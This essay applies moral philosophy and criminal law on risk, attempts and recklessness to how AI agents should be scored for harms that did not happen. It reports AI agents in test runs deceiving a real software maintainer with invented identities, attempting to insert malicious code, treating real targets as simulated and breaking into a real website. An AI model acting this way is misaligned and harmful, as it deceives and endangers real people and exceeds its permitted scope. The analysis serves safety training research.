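# Risk imposition, criminal attempt and moral luck as grounds for penalizing AI harm that never occurred

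## What it means to penalize harm that did not happen

An unrealized harm is a harm that an action risked or aimed at but that did not occur, as when a drunk driver gets home without hitting anyone or a poisoner's victim never drinks from the cup. Moral philosophers disagree about how such acts compare with acts that end in injury. Criminal law deals with them mainly as attempts or as recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Developers of AI agents face the same problem because they increasingly train and test agents in settings where a dangerous action damages nothing real. They must decide whether to penalize such actions, and how heavily.

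In July 2026, an AI agent in one such test tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models before their release, was running a routine cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and some safety filters off. The agent invented several identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes go in, to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

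Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that Mythos 5's actions affected real people and organizations in nine of its 43 runs. Somebody had to read the code and argue with people who did not exist. The agent therefore deceived a real person, and that harm did occur. The larger harm, malicious code inside software that other people use, did not. If Anthropic now trains a later model against this behaviour, part of what it penalizes is an attempt that failed because a stranger was paying attention.

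### How a score changes a model

An AI agent, in the sense that matters here, is a language model with access to software tools. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to list the files in a folder. That request is a tool call. A program carries it out and returns the result as text, the model writes its next request in the light of that text, and the loop runs until the task ends. The full record of the run (the model's reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned) is a trajectory. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDoG 1.5*, write a trajectory as a sequence of steps

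$$\mathcal{T} = \{t_1, \dots, t_n\}, \qquad t_i = (a_i, o_i),$$

where $a_i$ is an action and $o_i$ the observation that came back.

An observation is only text, and it can look the same whether or not it comes from a real disk. In a simulated environment, code or another language model produces the tool results, so nothing outside should change. Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had language models write small programs that imitate tools, and built 15,222 training tasks on them. One standard eight-core machine can hold more than 10,000 of these environments at once. The team acknowledges that the programs need few computing resources because they give up strict fidelity to the real world.

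Someone then has to grade the trajectories. A judge is the person or model that reads a trajectory and scores it. AgentDoG 1.5, which the Shanghai team published in May 2026, is a family of small judge models, and its basic rule is short. A trajectory is unsafe if and only if at least one step in it is unsafe:

$$y = \text{unsafe} \iff \exists i:\ \text{Unsafe}(t_i) = \text{True}.$$

The rule does not mention damage, but the judge must reason about the concrete consequences before giving a verdict, along with the agent's evidence, its intent and the effect on safety. Philosophers and lawyers have worked hard to keep these considerations apart, but the judge combines them in one label. In a simulated environment, the "concrete consequences" are fictional.

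The verdict can change a model in two ways. The first is fine-tuning, which trains an already trained model on further examples so that it becomes more likely to write text like them. This training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (billions of them in a typical language model) that determine its behaviour. The judge filters the examples. Liu and colleagues generated 32,787 pairs of trajectories, kept the 28,705 whose safe version passed the judge's checks, and mixed in 50,000 ordinary tool-use trajectories so that the model would not learn to refuse everything.

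Reinforcement learning dispenses with the model answer. The agent attempts a task several times (eight, in this work), each attempt receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm shifts the parameters toward whatever the better-scoring attempts did. The judge's safety score $S$ enters the reward $R$ alongside a utility score $U$, which the simulator computes by fixed rules from how well the agent did the task:

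$$R = \begin{cases} U & \text{for clean tasks} \\ S & \text{for malicious requests} \\ 0.25\,U S + 0.25\,S + 0.5\,U & \text{for injection attacks} \end{cases}$$

In an injection attack, an adversary hides hostile instructions in the material that the agent works with. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. An agent that finishes the task gets 1 if it acts safely and 0.5 if it doesn't. An agent that fails the task gets 0.25 if it acts safely and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty for unsafe conduct is therefore 0.5 for an agent that finishes and 0.25 for one that fails. An agent that finishes unsafely still gets more than one that fails safely, which the designers may or may not have wanted.

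All of this penalizes harm that did not happen. On AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents go along with harmful requests, the harm score of a small model (Qwen3.5-4B) fell from 57.5% to 28.5% after reinforcement learning alone, and to 18.0% when fine-tuning came first. After reinforcement learning alone, the model's success on ordinary tasks was roughly unchanged on one benchmark (77% before, 81% after) but fell from 49% to 19% on another.

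The judge also makes mistakes. On ATBench, a set of 1,000 audited trajectories, the four-billion-parameter version of AgentDoG 1.5 agreed with the correct label 72.4% of the time, and of the trajectories it called unsafe, 69.2% really were. A developer who relied on it there would be penalizing safe conduct in about three of every ten cases it flagged. (It did much better on an older benchmark, R-Judge, with 92.2% agreement.)

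### The backup example

The AISI incident has too much going on in it to carry an argument about principle. A simpler case helps.

An agent receives an instruction to free disk space. It finds a large folder and deletes it without checking whether the folder holds the only backup of somebody's records. Given everything the agent could see, the chance that it does is 1 in 1,000. Losing the only backup would cost 1,000 units (of money, say), and checking would have cost 0.01 units. These figures are stipulated; nobody measured them. The expected loss from deleting unchecked is

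$$\tfrac{1}{1000} \times 1000 = 1 \text{ unit},$$

a hundred times the cost of the check. If a check never misses, it remains worth making until the chance of disaster drops below 0.01/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. So the agent was careless by a wide margin, and 999 times in 1,000 nothing comes of it.

Under the Shanghai team's reward, this example counts as a clean task because the request is innocent and nobody is attacking the agent. The reward for clean tasks is $U$ alone, so the judge's opinion does not affect it. The careless agent gets the full reward for the space it freed, unless the simulator's own rules deduct something for the deletion.

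The example has four variants, and in each of them the backup survives or never existed:

- Luck: the folder did hold a backup, but copies happened to exist elsewhere. The agent did not know about them.
- Simulation: the folder existed only in a simulated environment, so there were no records to lose.
- Foiled intent: the agent wanted to destroy the backup and issued the command, and the system denied it permission.
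- Abandonment: the agent began the deletion and then stopped, before anything of value had gone.

In the luck variant, the agent acts exactly as it would in a case where harm results, but by chance no harm occurs. Philosophers call luck in how an action turns out "resultant luck", and they have long disagreed about whether it should matter.

Nothing is lost in the simulation variant either, but the probabilities differ. On the agent's evidence, a real folder carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, while a simulated one carried no chance of real loss, even if the agent could not tell that it was simulated. The nearest legal category is the impossible attempt, such as shooting a corpse in the belief that it is a living man. An agent's beliefs about its situation can also be hard to establish. In its first account of the July incident, AISI could not say to what extent the agent believed it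 was in a fictional test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that in AISI's later experiments the model agreed that attacking would be harmful and went ahead anyway, and that when researchers supplied evidence that its targets were real, it wrongly concluded that they were simulated. OpenAI (2026) describes a plainer mistake from a separate test, in which a target's made-up name matched a real web address and a configuration error had left the internet reachable. The model broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. An agent that has learned that any action is acceptable in a simulation may therefore cause real harm when it fails to recognize that a situation is real.

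In the foiled-intent variant, "wanted" can mean that the agent states in its reasoning that destroying the backup is its goal, and that its tool calls serve that goal. It need not imply feelings. The figure of 1 in 1,000 then no longer applies, because the agent isn't gambling that the folder is unimportant. The July incident comes closest to this variant, with the maintainer's refusal in place of the denied permission, but AISI concluded that the agent acted to complete its assigned task. The malicious code was therefore a means to another end, whereas the agent in the example seeks the destruction itself.

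There is some evidence on how often a model abandons an attack. Anthropic replayed the recorded trajectory of the incident many times, varying what the model saw. Once the attack was under way, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit proof that it was dealing with real developers. A warning in the model's notes before the attack began had a much larger effect, cutting the share of replays in which it attacked from 83% to 13%. AISI tried a comparable edit and saw no slowdown, according to The Indian Express, so the size of the effect may depend heavily on where the warning is placed and how it is worded. If the 2% figure carried over to training, a batch of eight attempts would have only about a 15% chance of including at least one in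 which the model stopped, and a judge that scored stopping the same as carrying on would waste that rare example.

### Wrong, penalizable, and by how much

People who argue about these cases often conflate three questions: whether the act was wrong, whether anyone may penalize it, and how large the penalty should be. Those who say "Nothing happened, so leave it alone" rule out a penalty because of the result, without considering whether the act was wrong. Others say "It could have wiped out the records, so treat it as if it had," which uses the wrongness of the act to set the size of the penalty before establishing that anyone may impose one.

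Whether the act was wrong depends on the agent, the evidence it had, and the people whose records were at stake. In the luck variant, deleting without checking was arguably wrong because the owner was owed more care. It is harder to say who was owed that care in the simulation, where there was no owner. In its October follow-up to the incident, AISI (2026) investigates failures of alignment, by which it means whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. An agent can fail that test without damaging anything. But failing to act as intended covers much more than acting wrongly, since it also includes formatting a table badly.

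Whether anyone may penalize an act depends partly on who would do the penalizing. Many wrongs, such as breaking a promise to a friend, are not a court's business, while cities fine people for parking offences that hardly anyone considers immoral. In training, penalties are even less tied to wrongdoing. An agent that fails a task gets a low reward, though nobody supposes that it did wrong by failing. A developer could therefore hold that deleting a simulated folder wrongs no one and still give it a low score, because the same habit would be dangerous on a real disk.

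There can also be reasons not to penalize bad conduct, such as an unreliable judge. The agent's instructions may be another reason. AISI found that in a number of the July runs, a misconfigured prompt had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope, and that nobody had told it what it was not allowed to do with the open internet. OpenAI notes, however, that the prompt did name the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. These facts would bear on blame and mitigation for a human defendant, and for a model they also affect what a penalty would teach, since a low score on an impossible task might discourage the deception or only persistence.

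A "yes" to the other two questions does not settle how large the penalty should be. For the unchecked deletion, one could defend a penalty of 1,000 units (the loss that might have followed), 1 unit (the expected loss), slightly more than 0.01 (enough to cancel what the agent saved by not checking), or nothing (the loss that did follow). A penalty that applies only when the harm occurs, in reality or in the simulation, is an outcome-based penalty. One proportional to the expected harm, whether or not harm follows, is a risk-based penalty. The foiled-intent variant needs a different calculation because the expected loss depends on how likely the system was to grant permission, which a judge may have no good way to estimate.

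A numerical penalty of this kind also works differently from a prison term. The algorithm that Liu and colleagues used, Group Sequence Policy Optimization, scores each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same task. If all eight attempts delete the folder without checking it and receive the same low score, the model learns nothing from them, however low that score is. The model can learn to be careful only if at least one attempt is careful and scores higher than the careless ones.

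The size of the penalty might even depend on the model. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models, replayed from the same kind of starting point, did so in 0 to 13%. If a penalty is meant to correct a tendency, Mythos 5 needs a much larger one than a model that almost never does this, even when both have done the same thing. Anyone who thinks a sentence should reflect what the offender did would find it odd to sentence two people so differently for the same act.

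## Whether imposing a risk is wrong when nobody is hurt

While Joe sleeps, Bill holds a revolver to his head and pulls the trigger for fun. One of the six chambers is loaded, but the gun does not fire, and Joe never learns what happened. Philosophers call this pure risk imposition, which means exposing someone to a risk that causes no injury, fear or other ill effect.

Most people judge that Bill acts wrongly, and *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking* (Maheshwari, 2024) takes that as common ground. The dispute is about why. The answer matters because the competing explanations lead to different conclusions in other cases, and a deletion in a simulated environment is a very different case. If Bill's act is wrong because of something it does to Joe, then a similar act with nobody in Joe's position either needs a different explanation or isn't wrong at all.

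### Three amounts of risk

The 1-in-1,000 chance in the backup example is an evidence-relative risk, which is the probability of harm given the evidence the agent had. "Risk" can also mean an objective chance, which does not depend on what anyone thinks. Writers on the ethics of risk often identify objective chance with relative frequency, or how often harm follows when people repeat that kind of act many times. A third meaning is belief-relative risk, the probability that the agent itself assigned, sensibly or not.

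These differ in the luck variant, in which copies existed elsewhere without the agent's knowledge. Suppose also that the agent was overconfident and put the chance of disaster at 1 in a million.

| Sense of risk | Chance of losing the records | Expected loss | Worth a check costing 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective, given the copies | 0 | 0 | No |
| Evidence-relative | 1 in 1,000 | 1 unit | Yes |
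| Belief-relative | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 units | No |

By its own reckoning the agent was right to skip the check, and the facts happened to bear it out. It was careless only on the evidence. (Whether a court would call that recklessness depends on what the agent was aware of.)

A frequency depends on which group is counted, and one case can belong to several groups. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 large folders holds the only backup of some data, but just 1 in 100,000 does on machines that copy their disks every night. Both figures apply to a large folder on such a machine. People can also seldom find out the objective chance. Rowe points out in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* that a view that rests on it can't easily guide anyone's conduct.

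### What Bill does to Joe

Claire Finkelstein argued in 2003 that if Bill plays Russian roulette on Joe, he harms Joe as soon as he pulls the trigger, even if the gun doesn't fire. She reasoned that people prefer not to be exposed to unwanted risks, and that thwarting their preferences makes them worse off. Stephen Perry objected that people can prefer almost anything, including danger. A newborn baby has no preferences about risk, yet playing Russian roulette on a baby is no better than playing it on Joe. Richard Arneson objected that a risk of suffering harm is not itself a harm.

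Treating a risk as a harm in proportion to its size also gives totals that are hard to accept. Suppose that Joe faces a one-in-six chance of being shot and his brother a one-in-two chance. Both are shot and suffer the same wound, worth 60 units of harm. Joe has then suffered 10 + 60 = 70 units and his brother 30 + 60 = 90, though their wounds are identical. Finkelstein answers that an injury absorbs the harm of the risk that led to it. Each man's total is then 60, but the bullet has made Joe worse off by 50 units and his brother by only 30, which is no easier to accept.

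Rowe argues against the idea that a probability could set back anyone's interests, beginning with belief-relative risk. In one case, Beth aims a revolver at Adam, who hasn't noticed her. She reasonably believes that she has loaded one bullet, but it is a blank. She thinks Adam has a one-in-six chance of dying, but her thinking so can do nothing to him.

For objective risk, Rowe imagines a machine that tumbles twenty lottery balls and fires a gun at Adam if it draws number 13. There is no risk before the machine starts, and the outcome is settled once a ball is drawn, so any harm done by the risk itself must occur while the balls are tumbling. If a guardian of Adam's interests knew from a perfect predictor that number 13 wouldn't come up, the guardian would pay nothing to stop the machine. Rowe infers that the tumbling doesn't make Adam worse off. One could reply that real guardians lack this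 knowledge and would pay a good deal. Rowe answers that the harm would then depend on somebody's ignorance, which leads back to the thoughts in Beth's head. The argument is weaker if the draw is truly undetermined, because then nobody could know the result in advance.

In *Risk, Death and Harm*, Adler (2003) argues that imposing a risk in the frequency sense should be neither a crime nor a ground for a civil suit, at least if the law requires harm.

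Risks can do harm through their effects. A pedestrian who sees a drunk driver coming is frightened, and an owner who hears that an agent deleted a folder without checking it may spend the weekend going through archives. But Joe suffers no such effects, so this more modest view doesn't explain what is wrong with Bill's act. Even when someone is afraid, the risk may not be the cause, since a person who mistakes a 1-in-1,000 danger for an even chance is frightened largely by the mistake.

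John Oberdiek has looked for a loss that Joe could suffer in his sleep. He begins with Joseph Raz's idea that people are autonomous only if they have an adequate range of acceptable options. A trap on a path removes the option of walking there safely, even if the walker never goes that way and never hears of it. Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk likewise removes safe options, and so sets back the person's interest in autonomy without affecting their body or mind.

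It is hard to say what remains of this loss of options once the risk has passed. In Jotwell, an online law journal, a reviewer of Oberdiek's article imagines someone aiming a revolver with one loaded chamber at a diner, who never notices, and pulling the trigger. If the gun doesn't go off, the diner has exactly the same options afterward as before. A reader of the review offered a counterexample with two threats, a gun that will kill you only if you sit still and a contraption that will kill you if you move at all. The gun closes one option and the contraption closes every option but one, so on Oberdiek's view the contraption should be much worse. Yet if you intend to stay in your chair, only the gun threatens you. The reader still allowed that lost options might be one reason among many why imposing a risk is wrong.

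The trap analogy also accounts poorly for the size of a risk. Oberdiek holds that the possibility of harm makes an option unsafe, and a trap that works one time in 200 makes harm possible just as surely as one that works half the time.

### A right against risk, and the trouble with toast

Perhaps Bill violates a right of Joe's by exposing him to a risk of harm, even though Joe ends up no worse off. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, lists the usual signs of a rights violation. No amount of pleasure could justify what Bill does, Joe or a bystander may use force to stop him, and it would be legitimate to punish him. This can't be the right not to be harmed, because nobody harmed Joe. So people must also have a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm.

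Nearly everything anyone does exposes somebody to some risk. In Smith's example, a man making toast gives his neighbour a minute chance of dying in a fire. Driving is much more dangerous. If every risk violates a right, and nobody may violate a right, then nobody may drive or make toast. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis, and it also arises for accounts that aren't based on rights. On Finkelstein's view, a driver harms everyone nearby who would rather be safe, and on Oberdiek's, which likens imposing a risk to laying a trap, a driver does this to people all over town.

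An obvious repair is a threshold, so that the right covers only risks above, say, 1 in 500,000. But suppose that Bill picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in one of its six chambers. Joe's chance of dying is now 1 in 600,000, which falls below the threshold, and what Bill does still seems outrageous. Thresholds also go wrong when a risk is spread over many people. In an example of David McCarthy's, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of harming his one neighbour, or in a river, with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of harming each of a million people downstream. If those chances are independent, the probability that the river harms at least one person is

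$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx 0.63.$$

A threshold set between the two individual risks would make only the pond case a violation, even though the river case is far more likely to hurt somebody.

McCarthy drops the threshold and accepts that every risk infringes a right, but he denies that rights are absolute. A person who will die without a drug may take it from somebody else's large stock, and this infringes the owner's right without being wrong. Ordinary driving would then be a justified infringement. Smith objects that this makes the right too weak, since it gives way to someone's wish for toast. It also leaves the difference between making toast and playing 100,000-revolver roulette unexplained, because both now infringe a right and both carry tiny risks. McCarthy, following a suggestion of Judith Jarvis Thomson's, explains the difference by intention. The roulette player means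 to impose the risk, while the man making toast merely foresees it. Smith replies with a case in which the man's toaster is broken and a third party offers him a slice of toast if he will play low-risk roulette on his neighbour. He agrees only because he is hungry and has no wish to endanger anyone, but his conduct is hardly any better than if he had meant to impose the risk.

Another way to avoid paralysis is to let people impose risks but require them to pay compensation. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examined both the threshold and a duty to compensate for every infringement. He found serious practical problems with each and concluded that the problem of paralysis seems to defeat the right unless someone gives an adequate account of where the threshold lies. Handfield and Pisciotta, however, defend McCarthy's proposal that people are liable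 for imposing the risk itself, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*. Endörfer gives compensation a more limited role, as a compromise that lets highly beneficial activities continue so long as anyone they harm is compensated. That may well be right for driving, but it doesn't help Joe, who has suffered no harm to be compensated for.

Driving could also be permissible because of how people share its dangers. A fairer test than adding up harms and benefits is whether the people who bear a risk also benefit from the practice that creates it. Drivers endanger one another to much the same degree, and all of them can use the roads. By contrast, Bill has all the fun while Joe bears all the danger. A utilitarian sum can't capture this difference. As the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* notes, it lets a large enough gain to one person justify a loss to another, and it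 doesn't distinguish between running a danger yourself and putting someone else in it. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) tries to develop a theory of rights that counts both the rights of those exposed to risks and the rights of those who impose them.

This works less well for infants, who never agreed to anything, and it applies awkwardly to AI agents, which have no records of their own to lose. The client who wanted disk space at least gets it, but a stranger whose files were in the folder gets nothing in return for the risk.

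A lot also depends on whether an act is judged before or after its outcome is known. Contractualists, who hold that an act must be justifiable to each person it affects, disagree about this. Beforehand, each road user can weigh a small risk against a real benefit, so driving is easy to justify. Afterwards, the justification must also hold for the road users who were killed. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends the later standpoint as viable, while admitting that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities.

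A limit based on repair is perhaps more useful for the backup example than any of the above. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes, among other things, that it is wrong to impose a risk of reparable harm greater than anyone could realistically repair. By that standard, the agent's gamble would be quite different if a clerk could retype the lost records from paper within a week than if they were the only copy of twenty years of measurements.

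Smith's own solution is to keep the threshold and change what it measures. Besides the probability of an outcome, one can ask how abnormal it would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, also take up the challenge to the purely probabilistic conception of risk. Rank possible worlds by abnormality, with $r(w) = 0$ for the most normal. The abnormality of harm $H$ given an action $a$ is then

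$$A(H \mid a) = \min_{w \in a \cap H} r(w) \; - \; \min_{w \in a} r(w),$$

the gap between the most normal worlds in which someone does $a$ and harm results, and the most normal worlds in which someone does $a$ at all. On Smith's proposal, an action infringes a person's right when the abnormality of its harming that person falls below some threshold. If Bill's gun kills Joe, nobody needs to ask how that could have happened. The bullet had to be in some chamber, and this one was as normal a place for it as any other. The abnormality is 0 however many revolvers there were. A death caused by toast needs faulty wiring, a gas leak or something else of the kind, so its abnormality is high.

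An agent that deletes an unexamined folder on an unfamiliar disk looks more like Bill than like the man with the toaster. Backups have to be stored somewhere, so the presence of one in that folder would need no special explanation, whether the odds were 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. The loss would need explaining if the agent had deleted a folder of temporary files where somebody had, against all custom, stored the only copy. An experienced engineer might distinguish the cases in much the same way.

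However, this view has the awkward implication that the river can be morally preferable to the pond if high fences and trespass laws keep people away from the river, because any poisoning would then need a special explanation. This holds even if so many people live downstream that the chance of harming somebody stays above 60%. Smith accepts this implication and suggests that anyone who can't should stop trying to derive the answer from rights alone.

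### Wrong because killing is wrong

An ordinary person would probably say that Bill shouldn't have done it because he could have killed Joe. This explains why risking a death is wrong by appealing to the wrongness of causing one, without reference to preferences or options.

*What's Wrong with Risk?* (Parr and Slavny 2019) develops this into a theory called the Buck-Passing Account. When it is wrong to risk doing something to a person, it is wrong because the agent raises the probability of the facts that would make doing it wrong. If killing Joe would be wrong because it violates his right to life, then it is wrong for Bill to risk killing him because that makes the violation more likely. The theory does not require risk to do any separate harm. It also explains why the gravity of a risk depends on the gravity of what the person risked, which the harm and autonomy views make hard to explain.

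Maheshwari thinks the Buck-Passing Account is nearly right. Her main objection concerns intentions. Suppose that Bill wants Joe dead, and that an intention to kill is part of what makes killing wrong. The account implies that Bill's act is wrong because it raises the probability that he will intend to kill Joe. But Bill already intends to kill Joe, and that intention counts against him directly, with no probability involved. She also suspects that the account is circular. Raising the probability of a wrongful killing is more or less the same as risking one, so the account comes close to the claim that risking is wrong because it is risking.

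Maheshwari's alternative, the Simple Account, grounds the wrongness of Bill's act in the general moral fact that killing is wrong. Thomson had argued that if no bullet was under the firing pin, Bill did not harm Joe, so nobody can appeal to a harm that never occurred. Maheshwari agrees that the explanation can't rest on the particular fact that Bill killed Joe, because he didn't, but she answers that the general fact that killing is wrong holds whether or not anyone ever kills.

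The answer is neat but limited. Maheshwari's formula begins "When it is wrong for an agent to purely risk", so it explains why wrongful risks are wrong without identifying which risks those are. Making toast also carries some risk of death, and killing is just as wrong in that case, so distinguishing Bill's act from making toast still requires a threshold, a justification or a fair exchange. She doesn't present the account as a rival to all the others, and allows that a full list of what is wrong with Bill's act might include lost freedom as well.

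### A folder with no owner

In the simulation variant, the folder holds nobody's records. There are no preferences to thwart, no one to frighten and no options to close off. There is no holder of a right either, so it makes no difference whether one measures the risk by probability or by normalcy. Joe slept through his danger, but he was there. An account that locates the wrong in what happens to the person at risk therefore explains nothing about this deletion. (A leaky simulation is another matter: OpenAI's misconfigured test exposed the people behind a real site to a real risk.)

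Maheshwari discusses a closer case, in which everything is as before except that Bill's gun is a fake and he doesn't know it. The objective chance of killing Joe is zero, and the one-in-six risk exists only relative to what Bill believes. She still counts the act as wrong for the same reason as before, namely that killing is wrong whether or not Bill's gun is real. She argues that theories which rely on effects on the victim can't support this conclusion.

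In the fake gun case, however, Joe is still asleep in front of the gun, and he could complain the next morning that Bill had been ready to gamble with his life. To match the simulated folder, Bill would have to fire the fake gun at a heap of pillows that he took for a person. Nobody could then complain, and whatever is wrong with the act, it would not wrong anyone.

Accounts based on evidence can accept this. Given the agent's evidence, the check was well worth making, so skipping it was a failure of care. The failure is the same in the simulation and luck variants because the agent saw the same text in both. Some philosophers will hesitate to call it a moral wrong when no one was in danger, but they can still agree that the agent fell short of a standard that exists to protect people.

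We can't reach a verdict using Parr and Slavny's theory until we choose a sense of probability. Deleting an invented folder has no objective chance of destroying anyone's records, but on the agent's evidence, the deletion raises that chance to 1 in 1,000.

The Simple Account also requires a choice between descriptions of the act. As far as the agent could tell, it risked destroying someone's only records, and destroying people's only records is wrong. But it is also true that the agent deleted a made-up folder in a test environment, which is not wrong. We can't use the type of act to decide whether the agent acted wrongly until we choose between these descriptions, and the natural basis for choosing is again what the agent had reason to believe.

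That can count in the agent's favour. Suppose its evidence supports a probability $p$ that the folder is simulated, and a real folder would still carry the 1-in-1,000 chance. The expected loss from deleting unchecked is then $(1-p) \times 1$ unit. At $p = 0.9$ it is 0.1 units, ten times the burden of checking. The check stops being worth making only when the evidence justifies more than 99% confidence that the folder is simulated, and an agent that merely assumes it is in a simulation has no such evidence.

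## Recklessness and negligence without a resulting injury

Suppose two agents delete the same folder without checking it, and only one of them noticed that it might hold a backup. Criminal law treats them differently, even though they did the same thing. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for legislatures, distinguishes four states of mind that a crime may require. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews the law of twenty-five American states whose culpability rules the Code has influenced.

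| State of mind | What the Code requires toward a harmful result | The backup example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | The agent deletes the folder in order to destroy the records |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | The agent wants only the disk space, but has read that the folder holds the sole copy |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The agent notes that the folder may hold a backup and deletes it anyway |
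| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but isn't | It never occurs to the agent that the folder may hold a backup |

For both recklessness and negligence, the Code also requires a "gross deviation" from the standard of conduct that the law expects, so an ordinary slip is not enough. When a statute doesn't specify a state of mind, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness, so liability can depend on whether the person noticed the risk.

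### Guilty of endangering someone

Many crimes of recklessness require a result. Reckless driving becomes manslaughter only if someone dies. Under Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code, however, a person commits a misdemeanor by recklessly engaging in conduct that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury".

In *State v. Meier* (1988), the Supreme Court of North Dakota had to decide whether a similar offence covered pointing an unloaded rifle at someone. Clarence Meier had fired two shots during a confrontation with two police officers at a farmhouse, then walked toward them, pointing the rifle at them. A deputy later found that it was empty. Meier argued that an empty rifle could not have created a substantial risk to anyone.

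The majority upheld his conviction because the rifle could have been loaded, and because the trial judge was not convinced that Meier knew otherwise. It relied partly on the official commentary to the Code. According to the commentary, a person who fires at an occupied building may be guilty even if everyone happens to be out, but a person who knows that nobody is inside is not reckless about anyone's death. Justice Gierke dissented. He thought that a court must establish whether the gun was loaded, as courts in Vermont and Alabama had held under their own statutes. (Vermont's statute now presumes danger whether or not the gun was loaded, in the version on WomensLaw's *Recklessly endangering another person*.)

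The judges were in effect disagreeing about which sense of risk counts. The majority used something close to evidence-relative risk. On that view, an agent that deletes a folder without examining it has taken a risk even if copies exist elsewhere. Gierke required an objective danger, so the copies would clear the agent. A simulated folder resembles the empty building in the commentary, so on the majority's approach it matters whether the agent knew the folder was simulated.

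The Code is stricter about guns, presuming recklessness when a person knowingly points a firearm at someone, whether or not he believed it was loaded. The prosecution still has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, but the presumption weakens the excuse that he thought the gun was empty. A developer could adopt a similar rule for irreversible commands, so that an agent wouldn't escape a low score by writing that the folder was probably simulated.

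These offences would not cover the loss of a backup even if the agent were a person, because they protect people's bodies and not their data. New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the second degree* also requires a substantial risk of serious physical injury. Vermont's maximum sentence is a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. Older codes were often narrower still. According to an official comment on Guam's code, in PolicyRisk's *Reckless Conduct; Defined and Punished*, the general offence replaced separate provisions on dangerous conduct.

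There are good reasons for these limits. When an offence is specific, such as driving above a speed limit, people know in advance what to avoid, and a court can establish the offence without estimating a probability. A general ban on unreasonable risks would extend to the use of ladders and toasters and leave prosecutors to choose among millions of offenders. When nobody is hurt, there may also be no complainant and little evidence of how large the risk was. A developer has the agent's full trajectory, so what the agent did is easier to establish. But an instruction to flag every unreasonable risk would give a judge model the same excessive discretion that a general ban would give a prosecutor.

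### The price of a precaution

A person is reckless when they know of a risk and take it without justification. A surgeon who operates knows that the patient may die, but usually isn't reckless because the risk is justified.

Lawyers often explain what counts as an unreasonable risk with a formula from a civil case of 1947, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner was at fault for leaving it unattended. He compared the burden of a precaution, $B$, with the probability of an accident, $P$, multiplied by the loss it would cause, $L$. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

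$$B < P \times L.$$

By skipping the check, the backup agent saved 0.01 but risked an expected loss of 1, a hundred times as much, so its choice fails the test.

This assumes that the check never misses. If it finds only a fraction $q$ of the backups, it saves $q$ units on average and is worth making if $q$ exceeds 1%. Even a hurried glance that would spot one backup in fifty is worth making, so the agent can't defend itself by pointing out that checks are unreliable.

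Hand's formula is a test for who must pay compensation, and criminal recklessness requires more. A hundredfold gap suggests a gross deviation, but the amounts at stake also matter. If one unit is a cent, the agent risked ten dollars to save a hundredth of a cent, which is foolish but hardly criminal. If one unit is a thousand dollars, it risked a million dollars to save ten, which is easier to call criminal.

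It is also unclear whether a 1 in 1,000 chance is "substantial". It isn't if the word means "fairly likely", but the Code requires courts to consider the nature and purpose of the conduct, which suggests that a small chance of a very large loss can qualify. The American criminal law theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan would drop the word because they think even a tiny risk is culpable when someone imposes it for a bad enough reason, a view that Bill's game with 100,000 revolvers supports.

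### Two boys and a burning bin

English law also doesn't require the risk to be substantial, but it does require the defendant to have been aware of it. It reached this position through a case in which two boys, aged 11 and 12, set fire to newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a plastic bin and left. The fire spread to the buildings and did about £1 million of damage. Everyone at the trial accepted that neither boy had realized it might spread.

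The trial judge had to apply the test from *R v Caldwell*, an earlier decision of the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. Under that test, people were reckless if they created an obvious and serious risk of damage and either recognized the risk or gave it no thought. The risk had to be obvious to an ordinary prudent person, so the judge told the jury to make no allowance for the boys' age, and the jury convicted them.

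Seneviratne's *Carry on Caldwell*, written before the boys' final appeal, describes the faults in the test. In one case a court reluctantly held that a 14-year-old girl of below-average intelligence was reckless, although she would not have seen the risk however hard she had thought. The test also had a gap, because people who considered whether there was a risk and wrongly concluded that there was none were arguably not reckless. An agent could have benefited from that gap if it wrote "this looks like a cache" before deleting the folder, but not if it wrote nothing.

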